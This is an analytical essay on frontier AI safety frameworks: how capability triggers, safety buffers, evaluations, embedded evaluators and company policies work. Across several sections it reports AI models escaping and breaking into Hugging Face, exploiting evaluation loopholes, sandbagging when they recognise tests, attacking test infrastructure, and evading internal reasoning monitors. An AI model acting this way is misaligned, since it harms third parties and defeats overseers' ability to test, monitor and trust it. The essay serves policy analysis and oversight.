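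In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the model had exploited an undiscovered flaw, escaped onto the internet and attacked another company. He argued that if this did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Fortune also reported the view that the threshold might require a more severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system.

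People could agree on what the model had done and still disagree about whether it met the trigger, because OpenAI had defined the trigger by the range of attacks a model could carry out. A trigger defined by behaviour, such as any unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems, would have left less room for disagreement. But it would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, and a developer could avoid triggering it by monitoring its models less closely.

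The break-in also had a victim, and incidents with victims often change policy whether or not a rule provides for them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called for more urgent work on monitoring and containment, citing the break-in and preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model called Astra might be Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework itself.

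Harm is the most direct evidence of risk, and lawmakers can define it in numbers. SB 1047 counted mass casualties and damage of more than $500 million as critical harms. A rule triggered by harm on that scale would take effect too late to prevent the catastrophe. Triggers based on harm suit dangers that first appear in small, survivable incidents, provided that someone reports them. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that compliance is low even when reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. They suggest that legal protection for those who report could help.

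### Rate of progress and the conduct of others

Some dangers may come from the speed of change more than from any single skill. Karnofsky's tripwire for AI research is met if AI can do all the work of a top company's main research teams at similar cost, or if AI, by any mechanism, dramatically accelerates progress compared with 2022–2024. Anthropic uses a similar threshold based on a doubling of the rate of progress.

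A rate-of-progress trigger could warn of dangers that nobody has listed, since faster research would bring every other capability closer. But a rate is calculated from two measurements, so it carries the errors of both and is not available until after the second, when the faster progress is already under way. The rate also depends on the index and the baseline, so a company that chooses its own can influence the result.

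The last kind of trigger depends on what a competitor does, and it can loosen a rule as well as tighten it. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the overall risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

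The argument for such a trigger is that one company's restraint prevents less harm once the same dangerous help is available elsewhere. But the company can't tell from a competitor's conduct how dangerous its own model is. Outsiders can easily observe a release but may struggle to judge the safeguards behind it, so a company that wants to relax its rules can interpret the facts in its favour. If several companies have the same clause, a lapse by one could lower the standard at all of them. The exception in Anthropic's 2023 policy for information spread by other companies' models guarded against a similar decline in standards.

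### How large should the safety buffer be?

Whatever quantity a rule uses, the trigger has to come before the danger. The necessary distance follows from a worst case. Suppose a model scores just below the threshold on the day of a test. Nobody learns that it has crossed until the next test, and the developer then needs time to put the required measures in place. Capability keeps rising throughout both periods. The test may also have understated the model's ability, which calls for an extra margin:

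**Safety buffer = growth rate × (interval between tests + time to put measures in place) + margin for measurement error**

If scores rise by 2 points a month, tests take place every 3 months and the measures take 6 months to put in place, the buffer is 2 × (3 + 6) = 18 points before any margin for error. If the danger becomes real at 80 points, the threshold has to be 62. If progress doubles to 4 points a month, the buffer grows to 36 points and the threshold falls to 44, so a model that scored 50 would be above the new threshold despite being well below the old one. If the tests can understate ability by 4 points, both thresholds fall by another 4, to 58 and 40.

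The formula also shows that, in the original example, preparing measures in advance reduces the buffer more than testing more often. Testing twice as often reduces it only from 18 points to 15. If the developer prepares most of the measures in advance, so that they take 1 month instead of 6, the buffer falls to 8. If the developer can freeze the model's capabilities during the six months it takes to build the safeguards, it needs a buffer of only 6 points.

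The growth rate in the formula has to be a forecast, because a company that uses last year's average will set its buffer too low when progress speeds up. The calculation also assumes smooth growth on a single scale, but a new model can gain many points at once, and an existing model can improve when someone connects it to better tools. For a quantity that multiplies, such as computing power, the buffer is a ratio. If the quantity grows tenfold a year, nine months of growth multiplies it by about 5.6.

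Company policies have often expressed the buffer in words. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model to keep the lower level of protection if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. That wording let the company adapt to changing circumstances, but an outsider could not use it to calculate when the buffer had run out.

### When should uncertain evidence count?

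A buffer allows for error in a score, but someone may still have to act on evidence that supports either conclusion. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *L* the loss from a missed danger. *F* would include the delay and the lost benefits of a model that turned out to be safe. If the developer acts, its expected cost from error is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *p* × *L*. Acting is better when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to:

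**Act when *p* > *F* / (*F* + *L*)**

If a missed danger does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm (*F* = 1 and *L* = 19), the developer should act when the probability of danger is above 1/20, or 5%, so it should act even when the model is probably safe. The cut-off is 50% if the two errors do equal harm, and about 1% if a false alarm costs $1 billion and a catastrophe costs $100 billion, Karnofsky's higher figure.

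The rule helps interpret phrases such as OpenAI's "cannot rule out". Taken literally, the phrase would require action every time, because some doubt always remains. In practice, a company must have some probability in mind below which it treats the danger as ruled out, and stating the two costs would show roughly what that probability should be.

The formula assumes that acting prevents the whole loss. If the safeguards would prevent only half of it, the cut-off in the example rises from 5% to about 9.5%, because acting achieves less. The rule also allows only two choices, but a developer could instead run more tests or release the model to a small group first. These options may be better if the delay does little harm and the new evidence could change the decision.

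The threshold also depends on whose losses are counted. The company bears most of the loss from a false alarm, while other people would bear most of the loss from a catastrophe. If the company expected to bear only a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, it would use *L* = 1.9 and wait until the probability of danger exceeded 34%. A company and a regulator could therefore accept the same evidence and formula but reach opposite decisions.

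The rule is even harder to apply to losses such as human extinction. As *L* grows, the cut-off approaches zero and almost any suspicion justifies action, so people end up debating how much weight such a loss deserves instead of how likely the danger is.

Finally, someone has to estimate *p*. Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks, which break a risk into linked steps, assign each step a probability that depends on the others, and update the estimates as evidence arrives. They demonstrate the method on phishing (tricking people into revealing information or granting access), for which past attacks provide data. Karnofsky points out that statistics on past catastrophes can't simply be applied to future AI systems, so estimates for the gravest risks will depend heavily on expert judgement.

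## How to establish that a trigger has been met

Experts usually start from test results when they judge a model, but a result alone doesn't establish that the model has reached a threshold. To determine whether a model has a capability described in words, evaluators build a threat model, choose a test, elicit the model's best performance, score it, interpret the score and decide whether the threshold has been reached. A mistake at any one step can make the conclusion unreliable.

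### From a described capability to a verdict

A threat model describes who might cause the harm, how they would do it and which obstacle AI would remove for them. In Karnofsky's weapons example, the obstacle is a lack of expert advice. But if novices fail mainly because they lack practical laboratory skills, an AI that answers every question correctly may help them little, and evaluators who test its knowledge will overestimate the danger.

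When a test substitutes for the real task, it is usually a set of questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial with novices, points out that experts write the questions for many of these tests in technical language, yet people often treat the scores as predictions of how much a model would help a novice, who may not know what to ask.

Evaluators then try to get the best performance they can from the model, which they call elicitation. A model may score low because it refuses a dangerous question, lacks a tool it needs or runs out of time, even though a determined user might get more from it. It also matters which version they test. Apollo Research, a group that studies whether models work covertly against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders have often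 tested only the final version, shortly before release. In its view, such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Scores can also be too high. The 2026 safety report by Bengio and colleagues says that models now exploit loopholes in evaluations more often, which earns them marks without the skill the test is meant to measure.

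The next step is to turn the score into an estimate of risk, which need not rise at the same rate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely, presumably because causing one takes more than laboratory skill.

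People who have seen the same evidence can still disagree about the final decision. METR had access to a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI research.

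### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

Evaluators can rule out a danger if a model fails a task that any dangerous model could do, despite serious attempts to elicit its best performance. To rule a danger in, they need evidence that the model can help someone do the real task or something equally difficult, which passing the easier test doesn't provide.

An invented example shows how the easy test loses its value. Suppose experts think there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. A dangerous model would pass the test 95% of the time, but a harmless one would pass only 10% of the time. If the model fails, the probability of danger falls to well under 1%:

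**(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 0.6%**

A few generations later, harmless models also know a great deal of biology and pass 90% of the time. If the experts again start at 10% and the model passes, the probability hardly moves:

**(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 10.5%**

The test questions haven't changed, but almost every model now passes, so the result no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones. The developer can no longer use the test as cheap evidence that a model is safe, and a pass is not real evidence that a model is dangerous. To find out whether it is, the developer needs harder tests, which take longer and cost more, and each new model adds to the uncertainty in the meantime.

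With the 5% cut-off from the earlier example of false alarms and missed dangers, the developer could carry on after a failed test, when the chance that the model is dangerous is 0.6%. After a passed test, that chance is 10.5%, so the developer should act even though the model is still almost 90% likely to be harmless.

### The zone of ambiguity in biology

In version 3.0 of its scaling policy, published in February 2026, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" about the biological risk from its own models. The models passed most of the tests that were quick and easy to run, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not support a strong argument that it was high either. Anthropic had also supported a large wet-lab trial, in which people do physical laboratory work, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful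 models are available by the time they finish.

The trial was probably one that the research group Active Site ran between June and August 2025. One of its researchers explained the motive in a post that METR (2026) published. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but nobody knew whether such a model could help novices do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

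Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Both had eight weeks to attempt a series of tasks that together represented the work of making a virus.

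*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* found that 5.2% of participants with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. This was four people compared with five, in groups of about 76. The *P* value was 0.759, so a difference at least this large would arise by chance about three-quarters of the time if AI made no difference.

The other results were more favourable to AI. The group with AI had more success on 16 of 17 smaller parts of the work, although Active Site describes this only as a positive trend. AI also reduced the time and the number of attempts participants needed to grow cells.

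So few people finished that the trial could have detected only a large effect on the main outcome. By a simple significance test, about 13 people in the AI group would have had to finish for the difference to be statistically significant. The trial would probably have missed a model that doubled a novice's chance of success.

Participants' use of the models also varied widely, from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) over the eight weeks. They had received four hours of training, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* suggests that effective use may require more skill at prompting than they had. The trial therefore measured what ordinary novices got from AI in eight weeks, whereas the malicious actor in Karnofsky's example has six months and a strong reason to learn to use the model well.

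AI helped novices much more in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of computer-based tasks that compared a group with AI models to a group with ordinary internet access. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17% and multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 4.2 (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). The largest gain was on a coding task, where the average score was 0.78 with AI and 0.17 without. The only test that showed no benefit required long written answers about virology, and the two groups scored similarly on it (0.53 with AI and 0.58 without).

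The two studies suggest that AI has helped novices much more with answering questions and writing code than with physical work. A developer that relied on the computer study alone might conclude too early that the danger is real. But the laboratory trial is only limited reassurance, because it covers models from mid-2025 and its paper appeared about eight months after the first sessions. If capability rises by 2 points a month, as in the earlier example of a safety buffer, the buffer must be 16 points larger to allow for an eight-month wait for results.

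The Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasters disagreed notably less about biological risk after seeing the trial's results and each other's estimates. Slow trials may be more useful for checking how well quick tests predict real performance than for deciding whether a particular model has reached a threshold.

Anthropic dealt with the ambiguity by applying the relevant safeguards as a precaution. But it found that its uncertainty weakened its case for other companies and governments to act as well. A developer can choose to be cautious on evidence that would not persuade a competitor to do the same. A regulator would face a similar problem if a company challenged its finding that a legal trigger had been met.

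### Models that recognise tests

All of this assumes that a model tries equally hard whether or not it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's joint work with OpenAI demonstrated that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how they behave.

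A model that recognises it is being tested, known as evaluation awareness, might behave better than usual or deliberately perform worse, which researchers call sandbagging. Good behaviour is then poor evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere, which weakens any trigger that depends on observed conduct. Sandbagging weakens capability triggers mainly when evaluators are trying to rule a danger out, because a model that fails a test may be hiding the skill. If the model passes, evaluators can conclude that it has the skill unless the test has a loophole.

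In the earlier example, a failed test reduced the probability of danger from 10% to 0.6%. Suppose instead that half of all dangerous models recognise the test and fail it on purpose. The probability after a failed test is then about 6%, which is above the 5% cut-off, so the developer should act on the same score that would otherwise have allowed it to carry on.

Repeating the test helps less than it would with ordinary errors, because a model that recognises one test will probably recognise similar ones. The safety buffer's margin for measurement error doesn't solve this either, since nobody knows how much ability a model might be hiding. Evaluators can look for other evidence in a model's written reasoning, its training records and its behaviour in everyday use inside the company. Outsiders need the developer's permission to see most of this.

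### Who may judge

The developer is the obvious choice to judge whether a trigger has been met because it has the most information, but it also stands to lose commercially if it finds that one has. Other possible judges have less at stake commercially but usually have less information.

| Judge | What it can see | Who controls publication | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything | The developer | It pays for the required measures |
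| Paid outside evaluator | What its contract allows, often only a nearly finished model | Depends on the contract | It may want more work from the developer |
| Embedded evaluator | Selected internal models, records and staff | The evaluator, subject to redactions | It relies on the developer for access |
| Government institute | What developers share or the law requires | The government, within any agreement | Its government may also want the industry to grow |
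| Auditor | What the applicable standard requires | Depends on the standard or the law | The audited company often pays |

Government institutes have already tested frontier models before release. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported working with the US and UK AI Safety Institutes and with independent groups. It gave outside assessors early versions of o3 and the version it intended to launch. OpenAI chose to provide this access, so the arrangement would be a much weaker check on a company that did not want to cooperate.

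An auditor checks a company's actions against a standard. This works well for establishing whether the company ran the evaluations it promised, on the right model and on time, but less well for deciding whether a loosely worded threshold, such as a "substantial" increase in risk, has been met.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, makes a broader version of this objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), which is about the risk that humanity loses control of AI. She argues that companies' claims about this risk are too general for anyone to verify or disprove, so outside groups should concentrate on producing evidence before they talk about auditing. She also wants them to publish as much of that evidence as possible, so that outside scientists could form their own views, competitors could learn from each other's methods, and companies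 would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly evaluators.

### The embedded-evaluator agreements

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced agreements for embedded evaluators, who work inside a company but for another organisation. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools.

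A Ukrainian report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), gives more of the terms. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks. It cannot veto METR's publications, but it can require redactions in narrow, pre-agreed categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. The comparison is somewhat generous, because Anthropic volunteered for this, while a bank cannot send its regulator away.

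METR published its first large assessment from inside Anthropic three weeks later. The work had begun in August under broader redaction terms, which let Anthropic remove any non-public information. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took METR eleven weeks, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and about fifteen interviews.

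METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative about risk, on the grounds that it could help other developers advance faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to describe, at least in general terms, the important evidence it had to leave out. Readers can learn what METR concluded but can't check much of the reasoning. METR (2025) had compared the redacted and unredacted drafts of an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by its models, and found the redactions justified on balance.

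OpenAI's agreements are more restrictive. In September 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the programme fell short of Altman's pledge.

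Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agrees that its access isn't comparable to an OpenAI employee's. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can examine a handful of models for six weeks from early December, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected alignment evaluations and many transcripts from past training and testing. OpenAI must approve the staff and any further access they request.

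Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce may disclose whether the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It cannot publish any results about internal-only models. This is a serious restriction for a contingency rule because some triggers, including those for AI research, could first be met by a model OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce could find evidence of this and be unable to tell the public, though its unredacted findings would still go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

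Apollo's pilot is longer, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. The most unusual restriction in the terms Mowshowitz quotes is that Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

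Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Von Arx thinks employees help outsiders find what the outsiders have missed. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

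### Money, careers and public verification

Anthropic does not pay METR for its work there, and OpenAI does not pay Transluce for its pilot. METR is funded by donations and has a published conflict-of-interest policy. Anthropic also wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. But investigations of frontier models need a lot of computing power, which developers often provide free. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of credits from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The inquiry also relied on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

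An evaluator may have other reasons to keep a developer happy. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a press report that Mowshowitz cites, though Goodfire reportedly declined. People also move between the two sides. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) is about verifying AI companies' claims. Since finishing their work on it, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves show how few people have the necessary expertise, though they do not discredit the work. OpenAI's programme includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods.

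Ziosi and colleagues examine how California should implement SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI. Under the approach they call "trust but verify", companies use their expertise to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies have the power to check their claims.

The study identifies several decisions that will determine how well this works, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials should sort incident reports. The level of detail matters most for contingency rules. If a framework states which test a company will run, how it will elicit the model's best performance and what score meets the trigger, an official can check whether the company followed it. If the framework commits the company only to act on "sufficient" evidence, the official has to repeat the whole judgement, probably with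 less information than the company.

Ziosi and colleagues also want California to strengthen its network of evaluators and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The state legislature has passed a separate bill, SB 813, under which California would certify independent organisations to test frontier models by January 2028.

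## What company frameworks require once a threshold is reached

When a developer concludes that a model has reached a threshold, most frameworks call for protections against misuse of the model and theft of its weights. Some add protections against misalignment, which means a model acting in ways its developer did not intend. Frameworks usually give a fairly detailed list of measures for the first dangerous threshold, but the measures for higher thresholds, where the danger is greater, are often vaguer or missing.

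### How the main safeguards work

A misuse classifier is an AI model that checks another model's conversations for dangerous content. In plans published in October 2024, Anthropic described classifiers that score an answer while the main model is still writing it, so that the system can cut it off. In slower checks that follow, a small model scans conversations and passes anything suspicious to a more capable one. If a jailbreak still gets through, staff patch the weakness and retrain the classifiers. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that a prototype had reduced the success rate of automatically generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, while using about 24% more computing power.

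Classifiers also block some people with good reasons to ask, such as safety testers. Access controls let a developer apply different restrictions to different users. Anthropic planned to relax its safeguards for partners after checking how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their work was. The options in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework include identity checks, limits on how much each customer can use a model, and release to gradually wider groups.

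Neither safeguard helps once someone has stolen the weights. Several developers measure their protection against theft on a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. The scale has five security levels (SL), each defined by the attackers a developer should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
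| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations, in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those organisations, in their top-priority operations |

RAND's SL3 is meant to withstand an attack by about ten experienced people with several months and $1 million. SL5 is meant to withstand about a thousand people with years to spend, $1 billion and the infrastructure of a state. RAND judged that SL5 was not currently achievable and that a developer would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. A framework that required SL5 for some capability would therefore effectively ban that capability until SL5 became achievable.

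Anthropic's 2024 plans would give employees only temporary access to model weights, and only after a colleague approved it. Staff computers would run only approved software, and fake weights would serve as bait to reveal intruders.

### The frameworks in force

OpenAI's framework follows the if-then form most closely. The latest published version, from April 2025, covers risks of "severe harm", meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. Each of its three areas has two thresholds, High and Critical.

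| Area | High | Required at High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Strong security, and misuse safeguards before outside release | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | The same, plus misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or carries out novel attacks given only a goal |
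| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Strong security | Fully automates AI research, for instance by sustaining five times the 2024 pace for several months |

At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. At High, development can continue, but release has to wait for the safeguards. The table has no column for the Critical measures because they are essentially the same in all three areas.

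At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the framework doesn't quantify what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, concluded that the framework committed the company to little on the level of assurance. The security requirements are easier to check because they include multi-factor authentication and independent audits, but they don't specify which attackers the measures together should stop.

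In May, OpenAI (2026) added a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties in California and the EU. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, but the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its September 2025 framework recommends roughly SL2 on RAND's security scale for models that can help with weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, SL3 for those that can substantially accelerate AI research and SL4 for those that can fully automate it. These security levels are only recommendations, but an internal governance body must approve a safety case before the general release of a model that has reached one of the misuse thresholds. Google DeepMind (2025) also applies some mitigations before a model reaches a critical level, as part of its normal development process. Version 3.1,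 from April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels in certain areas.

Anthropic has moved furthest from the original form. On 2 December 2026, its policy page still listed version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since 8 July, as current. The AI Safety Levels that organised the 2023 policy are now in an appendix. Since version 3.0, the policy has separated what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do from what it will do alone. Its own commitments centre on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for better safeguards, and Risk Reports, which assess the danger from its models. The policy still defines capability thresholds, including for chemical and biological weapons and for AI research, but reaching one no longer automatically triggers a complete, predetermined safety standard.

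The roadmap's goals can be specific. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, one goal was to find more serious jailbreaks internally than all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report weaknesses. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with bounties run against its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026, and declared the goal met in October, almost three months early. The reports are arguments rather than checklists. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight main claims, one of which is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and includes Claude's review of that argument.

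GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomed the policy's added transparency but noted that the policy still relies largely on self-reporting. Some outside checks have followed. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to help hold the company to its public mission, has been able to request external reviews of Risk Reports, and it must approve the reviewers.

Anthropic removed its general promise to pause from version 3.0, but clarified in version 3.1 that it can still pause whenever it sees fit. It did so on 30 November 2026, when it delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to develop new protections. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January.

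Four other large companies published frameworks in 2025 that left the decisions to people inside the company but differed over when to stop.

| Company | Thresholds | Main measures | Delay or halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Moderate, high and critical risk | Access restricted to a small team at high and critical | No release at high; development stops at critical |
| Microsoft | Low to critical risk | Security and misuse safeguards at high and critical | Pause if Microsoft cannot sufficiently reduce the risk |
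| Amazon | One critical threshold in each area | Security and misuse safeguards | No deployment without appropriate safeguards |
| xAI | Test scores, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | Refusal training and filters on what users ask | Possible, at xAI's discretion |

xAI's figure measures something different from the other thresholds. A model that knows how to make a weapon but refuses to explain it would meet xAI's standard, although a thief with the weights could remove the refusals.

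### Two precautionary activations in 2025

Anthropic first applied its level-3 protections (ASL-3) on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had reached the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. In one trial, participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. The groups were small and the task was written planning rather than laboratory work, so the result was far from proof that the model could help someone make a weapon.

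Anthropic's precautionary decision followed a rule in version 2.2 of its policy, which was in effect at the time. The rule required the company to act as though a model had crossed the threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it.

The new deployment measures included real-time classifiers narrowly targeted at help with these weapons, particularly long chains of assistance that would take someone through the whole process. They did not interfere with most other scientific questions. Anthropic also expanded its bug bounty and its monitoring for new jailbreaks. For security, it introduced more than 100 controls, including a requirement that two people authorise access to the model weights. It also limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because the weights are very large files, this limit would make them slow to copy and give staff a better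 chance of noticing a theft.

ASL-3 security was meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. Eight days before activating it, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It already excluded state-compromised insiders. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so the two standards are not equivalent despite their similar names.

OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as its first High-capability system in biology and chemistry. In June, as its models approached the threshold, OpenAI had publicly outlined plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing, work with outside experts and more security controls, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). When it released the agent, OpenAI acknowledged that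 it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

OpenAI trained the agent to refuse more requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. It also put two monitors on every conversation. A fast classifier checked whether the subject was biology, and a slower reasoning model then judged whether the content was dangerous. OpenAI could suspend or ban users whom the monitors flagged.

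OpenAI's framework did not require the company to treat an uncertain result as High. OpenAI bases each decision on a "holistic judgment" of the evidence, and promises only to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold. It could have kept the lower classification on the same evidence without clearly breaking its own rule. Keeping that classification would have been harder to justify under Anthropic's policy.

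Both activations cost the companies relatively little, because they could still sell their products and the safeguards mainly blocked questions that few customers needed to ask. The 2025 decisions show that developers will act on uncertain evidence when the measures are ready and affordable, but a measure that would stop development would be a harder test.

### Reaching a level with no written standard

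In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Its framework required a halt until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Axios reported that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August.

OpenAI halted only part of the work. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, it had already paused some of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts) for two weeks. After the Critical warning on 7 August, it paused only those activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

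On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the Astra model had met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and used them to run commands on the computer behind it. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account. OpenAI released the model two days after the announcement, having concluded that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk.

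Those safeguards were substantial. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. Tests based on the Hugging Face break-in gave models a chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving their assigned task. Sol tried to do so 56% of the time, and Astra never did. Inside OpenAI, automated monitors checked the model's reasoning and actions. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

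OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning revealed and could sometimes evade the internal monitors when researchers told it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI relied on evidence that Astra was less inclined to break its restrictions. This judgement may have been reasonable, but readers could not check it against a Critical standard because the framework did not contain one.

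OpenAI could argue that it complied because the duty to halt began only with the formal finding on 1 September, by which time it had specified the safeguards. But under that reading, a developer can avoid the halt by delaying its finding until the safeguards are ready. It also defines "adequate" when it already has a nearly finished product to sell. The main benefit of writing a rule in advance is that the developer sets that standard before it faces commercial pressure.

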